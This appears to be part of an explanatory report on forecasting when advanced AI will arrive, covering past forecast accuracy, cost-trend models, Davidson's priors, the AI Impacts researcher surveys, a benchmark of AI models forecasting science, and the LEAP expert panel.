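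The panel's 72% is 13 right out of 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20.

The scoring rule can decide whether a forecast counts as a success. Suppose a forecast made at the end of 2026 says that a certain AI system will arrive at the end of 2035, and a company finishes the system in 2030. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the forecast would be a success because the system exists by the forecast date. Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss because they allow 2.7 years either way, from spring 2033 to autumn 2038.

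"Could exist by 2035" is a question of the first kind, where a technology that arrives early still counts as a correct forecast. The higher hit rates therefore come from questions more like this one. They still don't give the probability that any particular forecast is right, because a forecaster can reach 76% by choosing technologies that are easy to predict.

### Existence compared with use

None of these studies graded the same technologies for both existence and use, so they can't show which is easier to predict. Kott and Perconti chose existence because it is easier to check, and because an army may not buy a new weapon until it has a war to fight. Their rule is close to the definition of a capability date, except that their graders used only public information and so would miss a system that a company had not disclosed.

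Kahn and Wiener's list contains forecasts that a technology will exist and forecasts that it will be widely used. The judges placed "pervasive business use of computers", a forecast of use, among the four best, and human hibernation, a forecast of existence, among the four worst. The TechCast project, which William Halal described in 2013, forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reported average errors of plus three and minus one years at a ten-year horizon, although the graders seem to have relied on expert opinion to decide when adoption had reached 30%. On this evidence, accuracy depends more on the field than on whether the forecast is about existence or use.

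The good record of forecasts about computing is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting AI. Albright, as quoted by Kott and Perconti, attributes that record to steady trends in the power and cost of computers that were already visible in 1967. Such trends help in forecasting more and cheaper computing, but are less helpful in forecasting a machine that does something no machine has done before.

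Forecasts of AGI have no comparable hit rate. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until AGI arrives, forecasts whose dates have passed are misses and the rest are unresolved, so the hit rate must be zero even if some of the unresolved forecasts are excellent.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), concludes that there is little of value to learn from past forecasting exercises, partly because so many forecasts were too imprecise to grade. Its criticism covers all four studies in the table.

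### Forecasting a cost instead of an event

Forecasters can do better when they have a number that someone has measured every year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such a forecast is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

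The drift is the average yearly change, and it is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive one year, the next year's change starts from that higher price rather than from the old trend line.

The forecaster extends the average drift of the past m years. Leaving out a correction for small samples, the expected squared error after τ years is:

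K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term, τ, grows because each year adds another shock. The second grows because the forecaster has measured the drift imperfectly, and that error accumulates every year. For a forecast nine years ahead based on 33 years of data, the terms are 9 and 81/33, or about 2.5. With only five years of data, the second term is 81/5, or 16.2, so uncertainty about the trend adds more to the forecast error than all the future shocks do. Forecasts that extend a measure of AI progress only a few years old run the same risk.

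Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the data available in a past year, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon, as expected from the formula, but they were larger than predicted because unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to carry over into the next. A fuller version of the formula corrects for this.

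The table applies the fuller version to solar panel prices, using the paper's inputs: $0.82 per watt in 2013, a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95% range | Chance that the price is higher than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 | 26% |
| 9 | $0.33 | $0.09–1.30 | 9% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.18 | 5% |

A forecaster looking nine years ahead can be fairly confident of the direction of change but not its size, since the top of the forecast range is about 15 times the bottom. The direction is easier to forecast over longer periods because the drift adds up faster than the errors.

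The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because it left out technologies that a forecaster in the past couldn't have known to drop. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks, so fast progress doesn't narrow the range of a forecast.

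Wright's law ties cost to the total number of units produced instead of to time. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on it usually miss in the same direction as time-based forecasts, and by a similar amount, so adding it as a second trend method gives less reassurance than it seems to.

Cost forecasts don't directly date a first-ever event. Forecasters can estimate the drift and shocks in a technology's cost from its past yearly changes, but they have no such record for a machine scientist, which hasn't existed in any past year. To get a date from a trend, they have to know what level of the measured quantity is enough, and nobody knows that for a new capability.

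Uncertainty about the threshold for a technology matters less when the trend is faster. Suppose a technology becomes possible once some input is cheap enough, but the forecaster knows the necessary price only to within a factor of ten. If the input gets cheaper at the rate of solar panels, that uncertainty alone spreads the predicted date over 23 years. At the rate of transistors, whose drift was −0.50, it spreads the date over less than five years. Models that use computing power to predict when AI will arrive depend on both the trend and the threshold.

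### Starting odds for something that has never happened

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to find reasonable odds of AGI without relying on any view of how close AI researchers are to building it. He defines AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI and that nobody has built AGI.

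Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from the number of times it has and hasn't happened. Applied to AGI, the rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He considers this absurdly high for an ambitious research project, so he lets the user choose the chance for the first year, p. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is:

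1 / (1/p + n)

His central value for p is 1/300. That amounts to saying in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. If nobody has built it by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure, and the chance for 2027 is 1 / (300 + 70), or 1 in 370. Each further failure adds one to the denominator. The chance that all nine years from 2027 to 2035 fail is:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 377/378 = 369/378

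The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is therefore 9/378, or about 2.4%. The result depends heavily on p:

| First-year chance (p) | Chance for 2027 | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 11% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 170 | 5.1% |
| 1/300 | 1 in 370 | 2.4% |
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.8% |

Seventy years without success have only lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the low figure for 2035 comes mostly from the choice of p. Davidson based that choice on comparisons with other kinds of achievement, such as 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached in a median time of 75 years. He calls all his arguments for p fairly weak, and thinks reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

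Attempts can also be counted by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. If each fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems counts as one attempt, a period of fast growth contains far more attempts than a decade of slow growth. With his central p, Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 by counting years, 8% by counting researchers' work and 15% by counting computing power. With a lower or higher p, the computing-power estimate ranges from 2% to 22%. Some of that extra probability has since gone, because computing power grew quickly after 2020 without producing AGI. He gave each method a weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and ended at about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

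A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejects the whole approach because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" that could have had a probability of success. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts. He compared his formula with one that requires researchers to complete several steps in order. The second gave much lower odds in the early years, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. That answers part of the objection, but nobody can measure p, the probability of success.

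Davidson treats the result as a prior, a probability to start from and then update, because he deliberately left out how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, which many people consider the most important evidence. His formula counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, regardless of how much AI improved in those years. In 2021 he thought the missing evidence should lower the odds for the next few years, since the best systems were then far from AGI. A forecaster today has to adjust for today's systems, and that could well raise the odds instead. The 2.4% is useful mainly for showing how much of a higher forecast must come from evidence about AI itself.

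### Asking AI models to forecast science

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, which have read far more science than any forecaster, can predict scientific advances. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, mostly from leading journals and, for AI, from lists of prominent papers and benchmark results. Six models answered questions about advances that became public after their training cutoff, the date their training data ends.

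The four kinds of question require a model to predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, choose which of four methods will make it possible, propose a method of its own, and predict the month in which the result will become public.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, picked the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its own proposals scored 5 out of 10. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, and no model exceeded 53%. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 57%. Every model also predicted dates that were too late on average, with average errors ranging from 5 months to 3 years.

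One pair of questions concerned drugs that act on the body's opioid receptors. By December 2025, researchers had shown that a new type could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without adding to their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that this was unlikely to happen by that date. It then answered "yes" to an altered version of the question in which the drugs did not strengthen or prolong the pain relief.

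This example suggests that the yes-or-no questions partly test knowledge of particular experiments rather than forecasting. Many of the false statements change a small detail of a real result, and telling the two apart requires knowing how that experiment turned out. GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances from before its cutoff, even though the answers could have been in its training data. A poor score on such questions is weak evidence about broader ones, such as whether AI will be able to run a research project by 2035.

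The late dates need similar caution because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allows that some projects will take until 2030 will look too late on average, because the projects that do take that long aren't in the sample. Wu and colleagues also report that predicting the average date of the advances after a model's cutoff every time would have scored much better than any model, but nobody could have known that average in advance.

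A separate question about the future avoids part of this problem, though it is only one case. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than any of the forecasts.

Human participants and GPT-4o were given the same background material and asked whether each of 100 advances in AI would happen. The participants were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. The participants answered after many of the results were public and had to skip any they recognised, so some of their lead may come from news they half remembered. Wu and colleagues did not compare people with GPT-5.4, which is much newer than GPT-4o.

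## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know more than most people about the present state of AI and how fast it is improving, which is evidence that Davidson's starting odds leave out. Since 2016, the Berkeley research organisation AI Impacts has asked thousands of them when machines will outperform human workers. In the 2023 survey, the average answer was an even chance by 2047 on one question and by 2116 on another, although the two questions describe almost the same event.

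### From answers to a date

The main account of the 2023 survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025). The team emailed everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It had 18,459 working addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

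In separate questions, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Each person's answers formed three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the sample received three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The other half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth gamma curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. This average reaches 50% in 2047, so that date isn't the answer of a typical respondent.

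A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of a respondent who put the chance at 90% within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. But the overall result barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly.

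The choice of average matters more. If three researchers give probabilities of 0%, 10% and 50% for the same year, the mean is 20% and the median is 10%. The real answers for the near future are similarly lopsided, so the mean that Grace and colleagues use gives earlier dates than the median would.

### The odds for 2035

Nobody asked about 2035 itself. The closest date was ten years ahead, or 2033, for which half of the respondents gave a probability directly. Adamczewski lists their unprocessed answers:

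| Question | Median for 2033 | Mean for 2033 | Median for 2043 | Mean for 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| FAOL | 0% | 6% | 2% | 12% |

The averaged curves, which combine both halves of the sample, give higher probabilities. The chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between the last two points gives about 28% by 2035. The chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't reach 10% until 2037.

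These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents were randomly assigned to give either probabilities or years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2057, 34 years away, while those who gave years reached 50% by 2040, 17 years away. The wording alone therefore moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

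The 13-year move still reflects a real change of opinion. Grace and colleagues found a clear shift among people who received the same version of the question in both years. Even the version that produced longer forecasts gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and took medians instead of means. With both changes, the chance of full automation reaches 20% only in 2048 and 50% in 2073. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement but has very little confidence that using medians is. The same survey can therefore yield a probability of about 28% for 2035 or one well below 20%, depending on how the analyst combines the answers. The respondents also disagreed widely. In his pooled results, the middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

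### The 69-year gap

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job or nearly every job.

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the FAOL definition adds that all occupations count as automatable once machines could be built to do them. This contradicts Sarma and colleagues' explanation that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which would make the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts a very long deployment lag. Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction and pictured real jobs disappearing, but nobody has measured how many, and the people who answered about HLMI had the same instruction.

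Both dates are therefore closer to when the capability exists than to when it is used. They could even fall slightly before the capability exists, because a machine can be feasible to build before anyone has built it.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differ in several ways that could contribute. People who answered about FAOL had first estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about which jobs are hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

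The words "task" and "occupation" may also bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests a separate piece of work that a machine can learn on its own, while a surgeon's job also includes judgement, responsibility and dealing with unexpected problems. Logically, this difference shouldn't matter, because those parts of the job are tasks too.

The averaging makes the FAOL date look more meaningful than it is. The average probability of full automation reaches 50% around 2116, but few respondents think the chance is about even then. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one.

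The gap shows that researchers as a group have no stable view of when machines will be able to do all human work. It doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves, because different random subsets of the sample answered the two questions. A forecaster who cites only 2047 is using the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention this earlier result, for HLMI, far more often than the 2116 one.

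### How soon progress would speed up

Respondents also estimated how likely global technological progress would be to become dramatically faster if HLMI arrived. The median estimate was 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty.

The typical respondent therefore thinks a quick jump is possible but unlikely, and an eventual one is probable. If the chance rises evenly between those two points, it reaches 50% about 16 years after HLMI. The actual wait could be shorter, because the chance may rise fastest in the early years, but it would still be longer than the few years Amodei allows for AI to spread through the economy. It is unclear from the answers whether respondents were thinking of slow adoption, slow experiments or something else.

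These medians allow a rough estimate for 2035. If HLMI arrives by 2033, a speed-up within two years would come by 2035. The averaged curve gives about a 24% chance of HLMI by 2033, and multiplying that by the 20% chance of a speed-up within two years gives just under 5%. This estimate is low because it leaves out cases where HLMI arrives well before 2033 but takes more than two years to speed up progress, and cases where it arrives in 2034 and speeds up progress immediately. It also leaves out any speed-up from AI that is excellent at research but falls short of HLMI.

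In a related question, respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer was "even chance", which covered 41 to 60%. This is higher than the 20% above, but the argument is only that the feedback "could" have this effect, which people can accept without expecting it to happen.

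Respondents also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Both figures are lower than those for faster progress, which suggests that some researchers expect large numbers of roughly human-level systems to be enough to speed up progress.

The median answers about faster progress after HLMI were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those seven years, the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, so watching AI improve led researchers to expect HLMI sooner but didn't change their expectations about its effect on progress.

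### Dates for research tasks

Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 individual tasks, with about 250 people per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

Advanced mathematics was among the exceptions. According to VentureBeat, researchers estimated it would be 22 years until AI could prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years until it could solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Counted from 2023, those dates are 2045 and 2050.

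The second date is three years later than the date for HLMI, although HLMI covers every task. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because HLMI only has to beat human mathematicians, who have solved just one of the seven problems. But the gap suggests that people who read "every task" don't always think of the hardest ones.

The dates forecast for mathematics may be far too late. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium problem, AI would have solved a famous open problem 24 years before the date by which the surveyed researchers gave it a 50% chance. One early success can't refute a 50% forecast, but the error would be large.

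Mathematics is also a poor guide to the sciences that depend on experiments. The survey's tasks included replicating a machine-learning paper and fine-tuning a language model, but its question about the job of AI researcher came closest to estimating when a whole research career could be automated. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date for automating that job moved earlier, while the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later.

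### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
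|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If the whole HLMI curve moved five years earlier along with its midpoint, the chance of HLMI by 2035 rose from about 28% to about 37%. This estimate extrapolates from a single published date and has all the same uncertainty about wording and averaging.

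The gap between the two questions has narrowed since 2022 but hasn't closed. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey couldn't explain it either.

The new HLMI date is also less unusual than it looks in the table. Müller and Bostrom asked experts a differently worded question about high-level machine intelligence in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which they posted online in 2025, reports that the experts gave even odds by 2040 to 2050. The new date is roughly the same, though it comes from a different group after a decade of rapid progress.

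### Who answered

A common objection to the 2023 survey is that 85% of the people contacted didn't reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who worried little about AI's risks had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her team also looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, and they expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier.

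This is a good defence against the suspicion that AI-safety activists produced the results, but it is less complete on dates. Grace's strongest check looked only at people who had given the subject little thought. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction was the same, but she reports no such check for the HLMI date. Comparing backgrounds also can't detect differences of opinion between people with the same background.

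The choice of whom to invite may affect the results more than who replied. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find researchers. Their views seem to differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories.

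*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic in which 91% of the company's employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The employees see unreleased systems before anyone else. They also chose to work at a company whose chief executive predicts a compressed century, and many gain financially if he is right. Adding more people like them to the AI Impacts sample would make its forecast dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

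### Whether researchers can forecast

Grace and colleagues point out that expertise in building AI doesn't imply skill at forecasting it. They count the wide disagreement among respondents and the effects of question wording as signs that their respondents aren't accurate forecasters. The changes in predicted dates between surveys are also hard to reconcile. The dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, but moved earlier for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires all of those tasks.

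Their defence is that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good, and that researchers know the technology and its history. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most respondents share, such as failing to think of the hardest tasks. Grace adds in the FAQ that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. Read that way, the survey is useful because it shows that researchers who publish on AI commonly see a substantial chance of HLMI by 2035, even though most of them think a later date more likely.

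The answers are also old by the time they appear in print. The journal published the 2023 survey two years after it was conducted, although a preprint came out within three months. The 2024 results took 21 months to appear. The forecast date for HLMI moved by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a delay of that length can make a result badly out of date.

Newer polls are hard to compare. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, and 22.3% answered that it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample was small, and the poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much less demanding standard than doing everything better and more cheaply. Asking the same people the same questions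 at short intervals would track changes in opinion more reliably. LEAP, the monthly expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses this approach.

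## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Forecasting panels ask the same people written questions repeatedly and score the answers once the outcomes are known. This can show whether individuals change their minds and, eventually, which of them forecast well. The AI Impacts surveys instead recruit a largely new group each time, and respondents earn nothing extra for being right.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls LEAP the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

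### Who is on LEAP and how it asks

In November 2025 the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

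About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's main lists of experts took part. That is less than half the response rate of the AI Impacts survey, although the institute may not have invited everyone on its lists. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the backgrounds of the people on the original lists, and the main results barely changed. As with the AI Impacts survey, reweighting can't correct for differences of opinion between people with the same background.

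LEAP gives some evidence on whether company staff expect faster progress than academics. The institute compared the four expert groups on every question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, only 20 of the industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the analysis could easily have missed a difference between those companies and everyone else.

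Every question comes with background data and resolution criteria. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster 90. LEAP also pays people more for accurate forecasts, using rules that make honesty the best strategy. The best-known such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect this score if she says so:

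0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

If she said 50%, she could expect 0.25, and if she said 0%, she could expect 0.20, so exaggerating in either direction costs her money.

Scoring only helps with questions that resolve soon. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2050 for decades, so the institute plans to identify the people who do best on short-term questions and look at their long-term forecasts. This assumes that people who are good at short-term forecasting are also good at long-term forecasting. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions with much nearer deadlines, which doesn't show that they can predict when a technology that has never existed will arrive.

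The panel has already raised its forecast of AI's impact once. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered in mid-2025 and about nine months later, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters.

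### The AGI question

In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
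- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a conditional median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

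Multiplying the conditional figures by 0.8 gives approximate overall odds:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Experts reported in a headline as expecting AGI by 2050 therefore give it about a 40% chance of arriving by then. The overall probability does not reach 50% until around 2057.

The chance by 2035 must be below 20%, because the forecast reaches 20% only at the end of 2039. If that 20% were spread evenly over the years from the survey to the end of 2039, the chance by the end of 2035 would be about 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because the yearly chance appears to rise over time, with another 20 percentage points added in only 11 years, from 2039 to 2050.

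Multiplying the medians is only approximate because the typical answer to one question and the typical answer to the other may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 100%, and their conditional chances by 2039 are 10%, 25% and 60%. The two medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. The median of the experts' own overall chances depends on who gave which answer:

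| Conditional chance by 2039 from the experts who said 50%, 80% and 100% | Their overall chances by 2039 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25%, 60% | 5%, 20%, 60% | 20% |
| 25%, 60%, 10% | 12.5%, 48%, 10% | 12.5% |
| 10%, 60%, 25% | 5%, 48%, 25% | 25% |

The shortcut works in the first row, where the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That pattern is plausible, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

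LEAP's date could also be several years later than the capability date. A system doesn't count if a company keeps it to itself or if it costs ten times as much as a human worker. Panelists need time to recognise what a system can do. The definition also covers far more than science, so an AI that excelled at research but was mediocre at legal work wouldn't meet it.

AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter than LEAP's because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers in its 2024 survey put the date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving at 2042, much earlier than LEAP's experts did. Some of the difference probably arises because AI Impacts takes means, which produce earlier dates than the medians LEAP reports. The rest could come from differences in respondents or wording, or from the additional wait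 for a product and a majority verdict.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Another LEAP question, from the first wave, addresses compressed science more directly. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, but nearly all breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people.

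Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. But LEAP had asked experts what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario was the best match, not how likely each scenario was. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that an expected share of votes doesn't reveal how likely the forecaster thinks the scenario is.

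Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of panelists would recognise it if it happened, and 10% would claim to see it if it didn't. The vote share she should expect on average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. Both differ from her own 20% probability, and some panelists may have ignored the wording and given their own probability instead.

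The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design by arguing that votes can be counted in 2030, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. That is a reasonable argument for asking about the vote, but also asking for each forecaster's own probability would have avoided the confusion. The 23% can't be used as the panel's probability of compressed science by 2030.

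Critics also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, including AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so panelists who expected less had no option of their own. The researchers replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario. That is true, but a list whose slowest option assumes this much progress may still have influenced people's idea of normal progress.

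The AGI question also relies on the panel's future verdict, but the answer is the probability of a majority rather than the size of the vote. The 80% is therefore the probability of a particular verdict from the panel, not a probability about the system itself.

### Capability and use in science

LEAP's second wave was about AI in science, which allows a comparison of what the same people expect AI to achieve and how widely they expect scientists and drug companies to use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. These are the median experts' answers:

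| Forecast | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% | 30–81% for 2040 |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that use AI | Not asked | About 30% | Not asked | 15–50% for 2030 |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% | 10–50% for 2040 |

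The rows show that panelists expect scientists to use AI widely well before it produces much of what patients buy. In 2022 only about 3% of papers in the three fields used AI, so the forecast for 2030 is a tenfold increase in eight years. Subtracting one row from another doesn't give a deployment lag, because the first row contains probabilities and the other two contain shares.

A paper may mention AI even if AI contributed very little to the work. The measure counts a routine analysis the same as a discovery, and some panelists gave low forecasts because they thought AI would become too ordinary to mention. The 30% forecast is therefore about how often scientists will report using AI rather than how much faster they will work.

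Long approval times delay the effect of AI progress on the drug forecast. One panelist put the median time for US approval at more than ten years. At that speed, drugs new to the market in 2040 would have entered the process around 2030, so the 25% forecast for 2040 would mostly reflect AI's ability to find drugs in the next few years. Large improvements in AI during the 2030s would have little effect on it unless testing also became faster.

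The median superforecaster expected 45% of these sales to come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. This is unusual, because superforecasters generally expect less AI progress than experts. Panelists with high forecasts thought AI would become a standard tool in drug discovery, or that a few very successful AI-discovered drugs could dominate sales. Those with low forecasts stressed that companies move slowly and that AI's early advantage in safety trials might not carry over to later trials of whether the drugs work.

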